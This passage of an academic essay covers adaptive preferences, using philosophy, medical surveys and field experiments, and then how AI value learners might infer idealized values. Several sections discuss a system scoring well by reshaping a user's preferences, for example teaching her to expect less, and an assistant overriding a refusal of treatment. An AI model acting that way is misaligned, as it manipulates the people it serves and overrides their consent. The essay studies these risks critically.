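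Before using a reversal as evidence, we have to ask whether anything the person learned could explain it. The prisoner has learned how bad being a prisoner is, which could explain why he would now rather be a guard than a prisoner. But he has learned nothing about civilian life that would explain why he would rather be a guard than go home.

### Asking people who have tried both

John Stuart Mill's method doesn't require moving anyone. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he held that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or nearly all the people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it. Elster would likewise give more weight to people who know both options. But Mill acknowledged that some people who have known the higher pleasures choose the lower ones, and he explained that they had lost their capacity for the higher. A supporter of city life could explain every worker's return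 to the farm the same way, and then no worker's choice would count as evidence against the city.

Khader's definition refers to how people would respond to better conditions, but it requires only that we believe they might change their minds. Almost anyone might, so her standard of flourishing mostly determines which preferences count as adaptive.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord designed their reversal test (2006) for people who oppose changing some quantity, such as average intelligence. Someone who thinks both an increase and a decrease would be bad should be able to explain why the present amount is best. If she can't, she may just be attached to the way things are. Suppose the nearest clinic is a day and a half away on foot, and the labourer wants it neither closer nor further away. It would be a surprising coincidence if that were the ideal distance.

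She could answer that any change is disruptive. Bostrom and Ord have a second version of the test for this objection. Suppose a landslide is about to make the walk longer, and the government plans to open a nursing post in the village to make up for it. Later the path will be clear again. If the labourer thinks now that it would be a mistake to close the post then, she doesn't really object to having care nearer than it is today. Nobody has to build anything to run this test, but it depends on her being able to imagine the nursing post, and people are poor at predicting how they would feel in unfamiliar circumstances.

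### Getting there by small improvements

Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, asks whether economists can still call one situation better than another if people's preferences depend on what they are used to. He uses "adaptive" in a different sense from Elster's. Preferences are adaptive in his sense if, whenever a person who is used to *x* prefers *y*, she still prefers *y* once she is used to it. For example, if someone living in Berlin would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris once she is used to living there. He also calls this "preference conservatism", because people value their present position more than they would from somewhere else. The definition doesn't imply that adaptive preferences are faulty, and even people whose preferences never change satisfy it.

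Such a person may prefer the farm while she lives on it and the city while she lives in it, which is the kind of reversal that Elster's condition rules out. Von Weizsäcker accepts it as normal. He asks whether she could get from one to the other by an "improvement sequence", a series of steps each of which she would welcome given what she was used to at the time. For example, the farm worker might refuse to move to the city tomorrow but welcome a seasonal job there, then a longer contract, and then a flat. If no such sequence leads back to the farm, the city is in a sense better for her.

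This makes sense only if improvement sequences don't cycle, but they can. Suppose a person ranks three bundles of goods as follows.

| What she is used to | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| *A* | *B*, *A*, *C* |
| *B* | *C*, *B*, *A* |
| *C* | *A*, *C*, *B* |

These preferences are adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense, but she would move from *A* to *B*, from *B* to *C*, and from *C* back to *A*, and welcome every move. He proves that adaptive preferences can't produce such circles if they are continuous, more of every good is better, and the preferences a person has at different times cross only in limited ways. Conversely, if there are no circles, and what people end up buying on a given budget doesn't depend on the preferences they started with, there is a fixed index *V* such that *V*(*y*) > *V*(*x*) whenever improvements lead from *x* to *y*. Economists could use this index much as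 they use fixed preferences.

The result explains what is wrong with Elster's trader, who always wants more of whichever good he has less of and ends up with less of both. Going back to the start would give him more of both, so it would complete a circle of improvements. His preferences therefore can't be adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense.

But the index ranks situations by where people's changing preferences lead, and those preferences can lead somewhere bad. A man might become addicted through a series of doses, wanting each more than the last and never wanting to cut back. The index would then rank the addiction above his earlier life. Von Weizsäcker also acknowledges that where people end up may depend on where they start, in which case they may well settle on something better only than the nearby alternatives. His theorems show when economists can speak consistently of improvement,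 but not whether a person who welcomed each step had learned anything.

### Patients who got an option back

Colostomies are an unusual chance to try Mill's method, because surgeons can reverse some of them. *Misremembering colostomies?* reports a postal survey of 195 patients, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed and regained normal bowel function. It also surveyed 567 members of the general public over the internet. All three groups valued life with a colostomy by the time trade-off method. Former patients valued it much less than current patients did, and about the same as the public did. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation* gives a gap of 0.20 between former and current patients, probably from the same survey. Former patients would therefore give up two more years of life than current patients would to avoid ten years with a colostomy.

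The current patients had usually lived without a colostomy before their operation, so both groups had tried both ways of living and still disagreed. Their disagreement therefore doesn't show that the current patients had adapted and the former patients knew better. Mill's method gives a clear answer only when nearly all the judges agree, and these judges seem to have favoured whichever condition they were in.

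The former patients may have misremembered. *Misremembering colostomies?* suggests that they relied on a theory about how a colostomy must have affected them. Other patients make similar mistakes. *Breast cancer survivors` recollection of their quality of life* compared the earlier reports of about 120 women with their later memories. The women remembered seven of ten aspects of their lives as worse than they had reported. Their average score for managing work and daily activities had been 72 out of 100, but they remembered it as 41. Their memory of their overall quality of life did not differ significantly from their earlier reports. Patients in *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms* eventually overestimated how much hernia and gall bladder surgery had improved their symptoms.

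On the other hand, *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures* found that people who had hip or knee replacements remembered their earlier health quite accurately. Even so, researchers who want to compare two conditions should ask people about the earlier one while they are still in it.

Current and former patients might disagree even if the former patients remembered the condition perfectly. *Making Everyone's Preferences Count* uses prospect theory, on which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. A current patient would see a reversal as a gain, while a former patient would see another colostomy as a loss. People usually give more weight to losses than to gains of the same size, so former patients could value a colostomy lower without having forgotten or learned anything. *Measuring Health-State Utility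 via Cured Patients* discusses using cured patients as judges, with colostomies as an example. Their opinions are worth having, but the survey is not a good reason to let them overrule people who still live with the condition.

The prospect of regaining an option can also affect people. Smith and colleagues asked patients with permanent or potentially reversible colostomies to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. Over six months, the average rating rose from 5.57 to 6.89 among patients with permanent colostomies and fell slightly, from 5.80 to 5.29, among the others. Only 33 of the original 71 patients gave ratings at both the beginning and the end. Whether a colostomy is reversible depends mostly on anatomy, so the difference probably doesn't come from the patients' personalities. A researcher who told the permanent group that a reversal might be possible could therefore make them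 less content, and might then mistake their discontent for what they had felt all along.

Kidney transplants are a different case. The dialysis patients in the mood study felt nearly as good as healthy people, yet still thought they would feel much better without kidney disease. Their moods had adapted, but they had not come to prefer dialysis. Recipients are often delighted with their transplants. One patient in *Life and expectations post-kidney transplant* was so happy to be off dialysis that they could almost forget having been on it. Recipients get used to being off dialysis too. A man in the British study *Changes in quality of life (QoL) and other patient-reported outcome measures* described a euphoria that "very gradually subsided to normality". He might have valued a transplant more highly in the first month than he would later.

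### Higher aspirations in India and Ethiopia

When an option opens for a whole community, researchers can compare that community with others where nothing changed. The Indian government reserved the leadership of some village councils for women and chose the villages at random. *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (Beaman, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) compared villages that had been assigned a female leader for two election cycles with villages that had never had a reserved post. It used 8,453 surveys of adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents in 495 villages. In the villages with female leaders, the gap between aspirations for boys and for girls was 25 percent smaller among parents and 32 percent smaller among adolescents. The gap in education between boys and girls disappeared, and girls spent less time on housework.

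Because the villages were chosen at random, the difference probably came from the leaders rather than from some villages being more open-minded to begin with. Beaman and colleagues found no change in young women's opportunities for work, and conclude that the leaders mainly served as role models. The girls therefore came to want more although their own job prospects had hardly changed. This fits what Elster calls release from adaptation. He thought that when a limit is removed, people either readapt to the new options or stop adapting altogether, and that wanting something still out of reach is a sign that they have stopped.

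About two thirds of the gap among adolescents remained. We can't conclude that this part reflects what girls really want, since the jobs were still missing and two terms may be too short to change what families expect. The results also don't show which girls had adapted. If a girl in one of these villages still wants to marry early, she may have adapted and not been influenced by the leaders, or early marriage may be what she really wants.

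In Ethiopia, researchers changed only what people knew about their options. Bernard, Dercon and colleagues (2014), in *The Future in Mind*, randomly invited people in rural areas to watch documentaries about people from similar communities who had succeeded in farming or business without help from the government or charities. A placebo group watched an Ethiopian entertainment programme, to test whether an outing and a film were enough to make a difference, and a third group only answered the survey. In a follow-up with the same main title, Bernard, Dercon and colleagues (2026) report that five years later, households that had seen the documentaries were investing more in farming, assets and their children's education. They think higher aspirations can explain this.

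The results are good evidence that some people had aimed low because of what seemed available. They spent money in line with their new aims, so they were not just giving interviewers more ambitious answers. The results are weaker evidence that the new aims were better informed. The documentaries showed people who had succeeded, and a film about neighbours who had borrowed money and lost their farms might have lowered aspirations for just as long.

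### How much to infer from persistence

A Bayesian calculation shows how far a test of this kind could change someone's mind. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a villager has always preferred to go untreated, and an official thinks it equally likely that she learned this preference, perhaps from bad treatment elsewhere, or merely adapted to having no clinic. A clinic then opens. The official thinks her preference would persist with probability 0.9 if she learned it and 0.4 if she adapted. If it does persist, the probability that she learned it is

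(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.45 / 0.65 ≈ 0.69.

If she starts going to the clinic instead, the probability that her old preference was learned falls to 0.05 / 0.35, or about 14 percent. The official would therefore learn more from a change of mind than from persistence.

These results depend on when the official asks. In the first month, the villager may keep her old habits whatever their origin, so an adapted preference might persist with probability 0.8. Many years later, she may have got used to having a clinic, and even a learned preference might have faded.

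| When the official asks | Persists if learned | Persists if adapted | Probability of learning if it persists | Probability of learning if it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a reasonable time | 0.9 | 0.4 | 69% | 14% |
| Too early | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| Very late | 0.5 | 0.3 | 63% | 42% |

If adapted preferences persisted as often as learned ones, the official's probability would stay at 50 percent. Brandt's example of the saver suggests that some adapted preferences are very persistent. Asking the villager again a month later doesn't help much, because a habit that lasted until the first interview will probably last until the second.

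The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Someone who initially saw a 20 percent chance that the villager had learned her preference would raise it to 36 percent if the preference persisted, while someone who started at 80 percent would raise it to 90 percent. Nussbaum and Barnes could therefore agree on every number in the middle columns of the table and still disagree about a particular person after the test.

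### Options that don't come back

Many people can't be tested this way because the missing option can't be restored. Nobody can give the paralysed teacher back the use of his legs, or give a woman of sixty the schooling she missed and the career that might have followed. Other options come back in a different form. If a treatment let the teacher walk again at fifty-five, he couldn't climb as he did at thirty, and he might stay with his choir for that reason. Some of the patients and carers in *Characterizing the Experiences and Educational Needs of Patients and Caregivers* expected a kidney transplant to be a cure, and were disappointed to find that it is another form of treatment. A person who turns down the lesser version of an option might still have wanted the original.

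A deaf adult who never heard speech as a child is in a similar position. If she tries an implant and stops using it, we learn something about what an implant offers her now, but little about whether she would have valued hearing from birth.

How much this matters depends on what the test is for. A government doesn't need to know whether the labourer has adapted before it builds a clinic, since she can ignore it if she doesn't want it, and her choices afterwards will provide some evidence. But when an option is hard to undo, as with an operation on a child, the evidence would come after the decision, from someone the decision had helped to form.

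## What an AI system that learns idealized values can infer

The labourer's choices after a clinic opens may show something about what she wanted before, but an AI system that advises her today doesn't have that evidence. Some researchers want to build idealizing value learners, which are AI systems that act on what people would value under better conditions and not only on what they now choose. The designers of such a system would in effect be applying a full-information account of well-being, and would have to decide which conditions count as better.

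### Extrapolated volition

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early and ambitious version of the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision to take box A from his volition, which is to have box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on the volition of humankind, meaning what people would wish if they "knew more", "thought faster", "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together", as far as their wishes then agreed.

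He was describing a starting point for a future superintelligence, not a way to treat a single user. But we can still ask which of his clauses would remove a harmful adaptation.

Knowing more would help a labourer who doesn't know that her illness is treatable. It would do less for someone who knows the facts and accepts her position, and Brandt's procedure has the same limit. Thinking faster mostly helps people find better ways to get what they already want.

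The clause about being the people we wish we were looks more promising. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting others. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This works because Fred has an ideal that condemns his desire. A labourer who wishes she were braver about asking for help has such an ideal too. But if she wishes she were more patient and less trouble to her family, becoming that person would make her want the clinic even less.

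Growing up farther together might change the ideal itself. If Jayamma had grown up among men who treated her as an equal, she would probably object to her wages. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that make people nicer, and he allows it to leave out others. He doesn't say whether someone like Jayamma would grow up among men who treat her as an equal or among the men at the kiln. He also wants the process to count only the desires people would want counted, but a woman who is proud of her deference would want it counted.

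A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes people who know themselves perfectly and have better self-control. These traits would help someone who keeps breaking her resolutions, but they wouldn't change a woman who easily lives up to a standard that harms her.

Yudkowsky is much more cautious about what people should do for each other. He thinks a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, and that if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He didn't apply this limit to his imagined superintelligence. An assistant that books the labourer's appointments seems closer to the helpful person than to the superintelligence, since it knows little about her and she can object.

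### From preferences to interests and reasons

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks whether AI should follow people's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. He objects to relying on revealed preferences, which are those people show in their behaviour, because people sometimes want what harms them, because they have preferences about how others should live, and because preferences are adaptive. On adaptive preferences he quotes Sen, and warns that a system could act on data that reflects "entrenched discrimination".

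Suppose a job-matching system detects that women near Jayamma's kiln never apply for skilled jobs, and stops showing them any. It would follow their revealed preferences almost perfectly, but it would also make them even less likely to apply.

Gabriel thinks informed preferences would be better, but he points out that a well-informed person can still have any aim, including a harmful one. Interests, such as health, education and a sense of self-worth, avoid this problem, and he thinks people disagree relatively little about them. That seems right about clean water but less so about walking or hearing. A system that counts physical health as an interest might keep recommending treatments to the paralysed teacher. Gabriel ends by looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, partly because interests don't settle conflicts between people.

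Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. On this view, a preference is evidence about those reasons and values, not the thing a system should ultimately serve. The labourer might refuse a clinic visit because a nurse once humiliated her, in which case a different clinic would help, or because the bus fare would use up the money for a day's food, in which case a free bus would help.

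"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, such as the role of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate these standards. This handles the labourer's case better than preference-matching does, since a good assistant would want to know why she refused. But Sen's point about bargaining also applies to this negotiation, because people who think little of their own interests may accept standards that do little for them.

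Later work considers institutions and change over time. According to Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026), *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) treats values as layered structures that run through organizations as well as software, but offers no mechanism for bringing this about. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that systems that align users strongly with their past preferences become more misaligned as society changes. In the Indian villages that got female leaders, a system trained on what parents used to want for their daughters would have kept recommending less schooling after the parents began to hope for more.

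### What choices leave out

All these proposals need some way to find out what people value, and choices are an obvious source. Many learning systems assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. If *U*(*c*) is the value of option *c* to a person, the probability that she chooses it is

P(*c*) = exp(β*U*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*k*)),

where the sum runs over every option *k* she has, and β measures how reliably she picks what is better for her.

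Lata and Devi (both invented) live in a village without a clinic. When they are ill, they can rest or take a herbal remedy. Their values are as follows, with β equal to 1.

| | Rest | Remedy | Clinic (unavailable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lata | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Devi | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Each woman takes the remedy with probability *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 73 percent. The clinic's value doesn't appear in this calculation because the sum covers only the options they have, so a system that watched a thousand illnesses would learn nothing about how much either woman values a clinic. Suppose Devi used to value clinics at 3, as Lata does, and changed when the nearest one closed. The system couldn't tell that Devi's ranking had changed and Lata's hadn't. If a clinic opened, Lata would go there for about 84 percent of her illnesses and Devi for about 9 percent.

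An assistant that could talk to Lata and Devi would do better, because Lata would say she wanted a clinic. But Devi would say she didn't, and the assistant would still have to judge whether she had adapted to her circumstances or had learned something about clinics.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that missing options aren't the only obstacle to inferring values from behaviour. Behaviour depends both on what people want and on how well they pursue it, and an observer sees only the behaviour. If we reverse the sign of every value in the table and set β to −1, the formula gives the same probabilities. A woman who tends to choose what she likes therefore looks the same as one who tends to choose what she hates. A preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude the second woman because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report, Armstrong and Mindermann found that simplicity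 can't separate the sensible explanations from the absurd ones.

In practice, designers can rule out the explanation that a woman chooses what she hates, because nobody finds it plausible. Adaptation is harder because a poor person's refusal could plausibly be either a mistake or sincere. Whether the system treats such refusals as mistakes will depend on which explanation its designer assumes.

### When the system changes what people want

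A system that talks to people every day may also change the preferences it is trying to learn. Kanwal and Tran describe a 2024 model of this by Micah Carroll and colleagues. Normally, a fixed reward function scores how well a learning system does. In Carroll's model, the reward function represents what the person currently wants, and the system's actions can change it.

It then matters which of the labourer's preferences the system serves. If designers score a health adviser by how satisfied she says she is after a year, it can score well by getting her treated or by teaching her to expect less. If they score it by how well it meets the wants she started with, mentioning a clinic she wasn't asking for won't raise its score.

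Carroll and colleagues considered a cautious rule that lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function. Suppose doing nothing scores 0, while repeatedly urging the labourer to see a doctor scores −1 by her present values, because she finds it tiresome, and +5 by the values she would have after treatment. The rule forbids the urging because of the −1. Mentioning the clinic once might score 0 and +2, which the rule allows. Doing nothing is always allowed, and Kanwal and Tran expect that the rule would often recommend it. The rule would protect the teacher from meddling, but it might leave the labourer untreated.

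Kanwal and Tran presented their own proposal, Constructive Alignment, at a workshop in January 2026. They think AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and they propose limits on that influence. One of these limits applies to the gap between a person's preferences under the system and what they would have been under some baseline. The gap may not exceed a set amount at any one time, and its total over time may not exceed another set amount.

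In an invented example, the labourer's wish for treatment, on a scale from 0 to 10, changes as follows.

| Month | With an AI adviser | With no adviser | With a visiting nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 7 |

Suppose the limits are 4 in any month and 8 in total. If the baseline is no adviser, the gaps are 1, 3 and 6, so the adviser breaks both limits. If the baseline is the nurse, the gaps are 0, 0 and 1, and the adviser may go ahead. The choice of baseline therefore largely decides what happens to her. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary, and suggest a human tutor for education. They also admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect structural harm such as discrimination. Someone then has to judge whose preferences reflect such harm, and Nussbaum and her critics disagree about that.

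The other constraints would affect the labourer differently. The system may correct her factual beliefs but must not make them less accurate, and it must not treat a moral disagreement as an error. It should avoid creating conflict between her immediate wants, goals, sense of who she is and values. This seems risky for people with adaptive preferences. A woman who half wants a doctor but thinks that decent women don't trouble doctors could resolve the conflict by losing the want. The system should also act in ways she will endorse later, but she might endorse whichever life she got used to, as Noor would.

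The last constraint is probably the most useful for her. It requires a system to preserve or expand a person's options when it is unsure what that person wants. Kanwal and Tran offer all this as a sketch and leave open how to measure most of the quantities.

### Learning from outsiders

If a person's choices don't show how much she values an option she doesn't have, a system has to estimate it from something else. Language models learn largely from what people have written, and most people who write about a condition may never have had it. The paralysed teacher's daily choices never include walking, and a system that relied on the public's view of paralysis instead would greatly overestimate how much he wanted a cure.

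Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, asked four models to predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 survey respondents in 64 countries. Unemployed people and people in poor health were less satisfied than others, but by less than the models predicted. The models also underestimated how much satisfaction depended on feeling free and, in less developed countries, on income. Their errors were particularly large for the least satisfied people. A system with these faults could overestimate the teacher's misery and underestimate the labourer's.

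The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two others of similar age, and newer ones may predict better. But a model can improve at predicting what the public thinks without learning what a life is like. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and 2,907 Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. They estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86 to 92 percent of pairs. Its choice also predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. But the Americans were judging lives they hadn't lived. If people misjudge life on dialysis, a model that matches them closely will misjudge it too.

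Studies of disability have found errors in more than one direction. In *AccessEval* (2025), models' answers to questions that mentioned a hearing impairment were over 67 percent more negative in tone than answers to neutral versions. The scoring may explain part of this difference. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) notes that automated ratings can treat the mere mention of disability as negative. But the quality of the answers also fell. Answers about mobility often relied on outdated assumptions and failed to suggest suitable accommodations.

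*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) found something closer to the opposite when it compared posts that models wrote about disability with disabled people's own posts on Reddit. Many of the real posts dwelt on exhaustion and frustration and didn't present suffering as a chance to grow. People may post more when things are going badly, so Reddit isn't a fair sample of disabled lives either. Models can also make both errors at once. Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate* (2026) describes a study in which AI-written stories tended to portray people with intellectual disabilities as inspiring, but often showed hesitation about including them.

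Outsiders' judgments about what support someone needs also depend on who the outsiders are. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) compared models' decisions about support with those of physicians and psychologists. The two professions judged people's level of functioning similarly, but physicians were less likely to say that someone needed long-term care or help, and the models' decisions resembled the physicians'. Most models also took living independently to mean eating, washing, dressing and moving about, so a man who can dress himself but can't deal with his landlord might get no help. *Common Sense or Ableism* (Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) raises a related worry that the expected answers in tests of common sense may not apply to disabled people.

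Designers could train models on more of what disabled people say. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that giving a model research findings from underrepresented places substantially improved its predictions, though a significant gap remained. But more testimony from contented people would correct a model's view of the teacher and might make it too likely to accept the labourer's contentment. The same training can't fix both problems unless the system has some other way to distinguish the two cases.

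### Entrenching deprivation or overriding experience

A system can fail the labourer by taking her contentment as the final word on what she values, or the teacher by dismissing his as a symptom of his circumstances. It doesn't always need to know which kind of person it is dealing with, because some actions work fairly well for both.

Suppose an assistant can say nothing to a user about a new clinic, offer once to arrange a visit and accept her answer, or arrange treatment without asking her. Either she would be glad of treatment once she knew what it was like, or she has good reasons to refuse it. The losses below are invented.

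| Action | Loss if she would be glad of it | Loss if she has good reasons to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Offer once | 2 | 0.5 |
| Arrange it without asking | 1 | 10 |

If *p* is the probability that she would be glad of it, the expected losses are 10*p*, 0.5 + 1.5*p* and 10 − 9*p*. Offering has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between about 6 and 90 percent, so the assistant can choose it even when very unsure whether she would be glad.

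If her adaptation is so deep that she would turn down the offer even though treatment would be good for her, the loss from offering might be 9 instead of 2. Offering is then the best choice only when the probability that treatment would be good for her is between about 33 and 54 percent. Above that range, treating her without her consent comes out best in the calculation. Most people would reject this at any probability, because she has a right to refuse and the calculation leaves rights out. A designer who agrees should build in that right directly rather than rely on the system being unsure enough to respect it.

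Asking works very well for the teacher, who can explain what he misses and what he doesn't. It also helps people like Lata, who have wanted something all along. It helps less with Devi. Kanwal and Tran point out that people often form their preferences while answering, so the wording and order of questions can change what they say. An assistant that asked Devi about clinics every week would also pressure her.

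Giving her more options would help her more than asking her another question. An assistant can find out when a mobile clinic visits and whether there is a bus. It can't build a clinic, and if it only serves individual users, it may never tell the government that one is missing. Someone also has to decide which options are worth adding. The teacher, for example, would probably welcome news of a station with a lift but might be tired of hearing about experimental surgery.

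Leaving choices reversible limits the damage from either mistake. Yudkowsky wanted his system to keep options open where it couldn't predict what people would decide, and to require much less certainty to prevent something than to cause it. That caution suits a decision about operating on a healthy child, but it suits the labourer less well if she has an infection, because waiting for her to change her mind can also do permanent harm. In that case, the assistant should tell her plainly what will happen without treatment, even if she has said she doesn't want to see a doctor.
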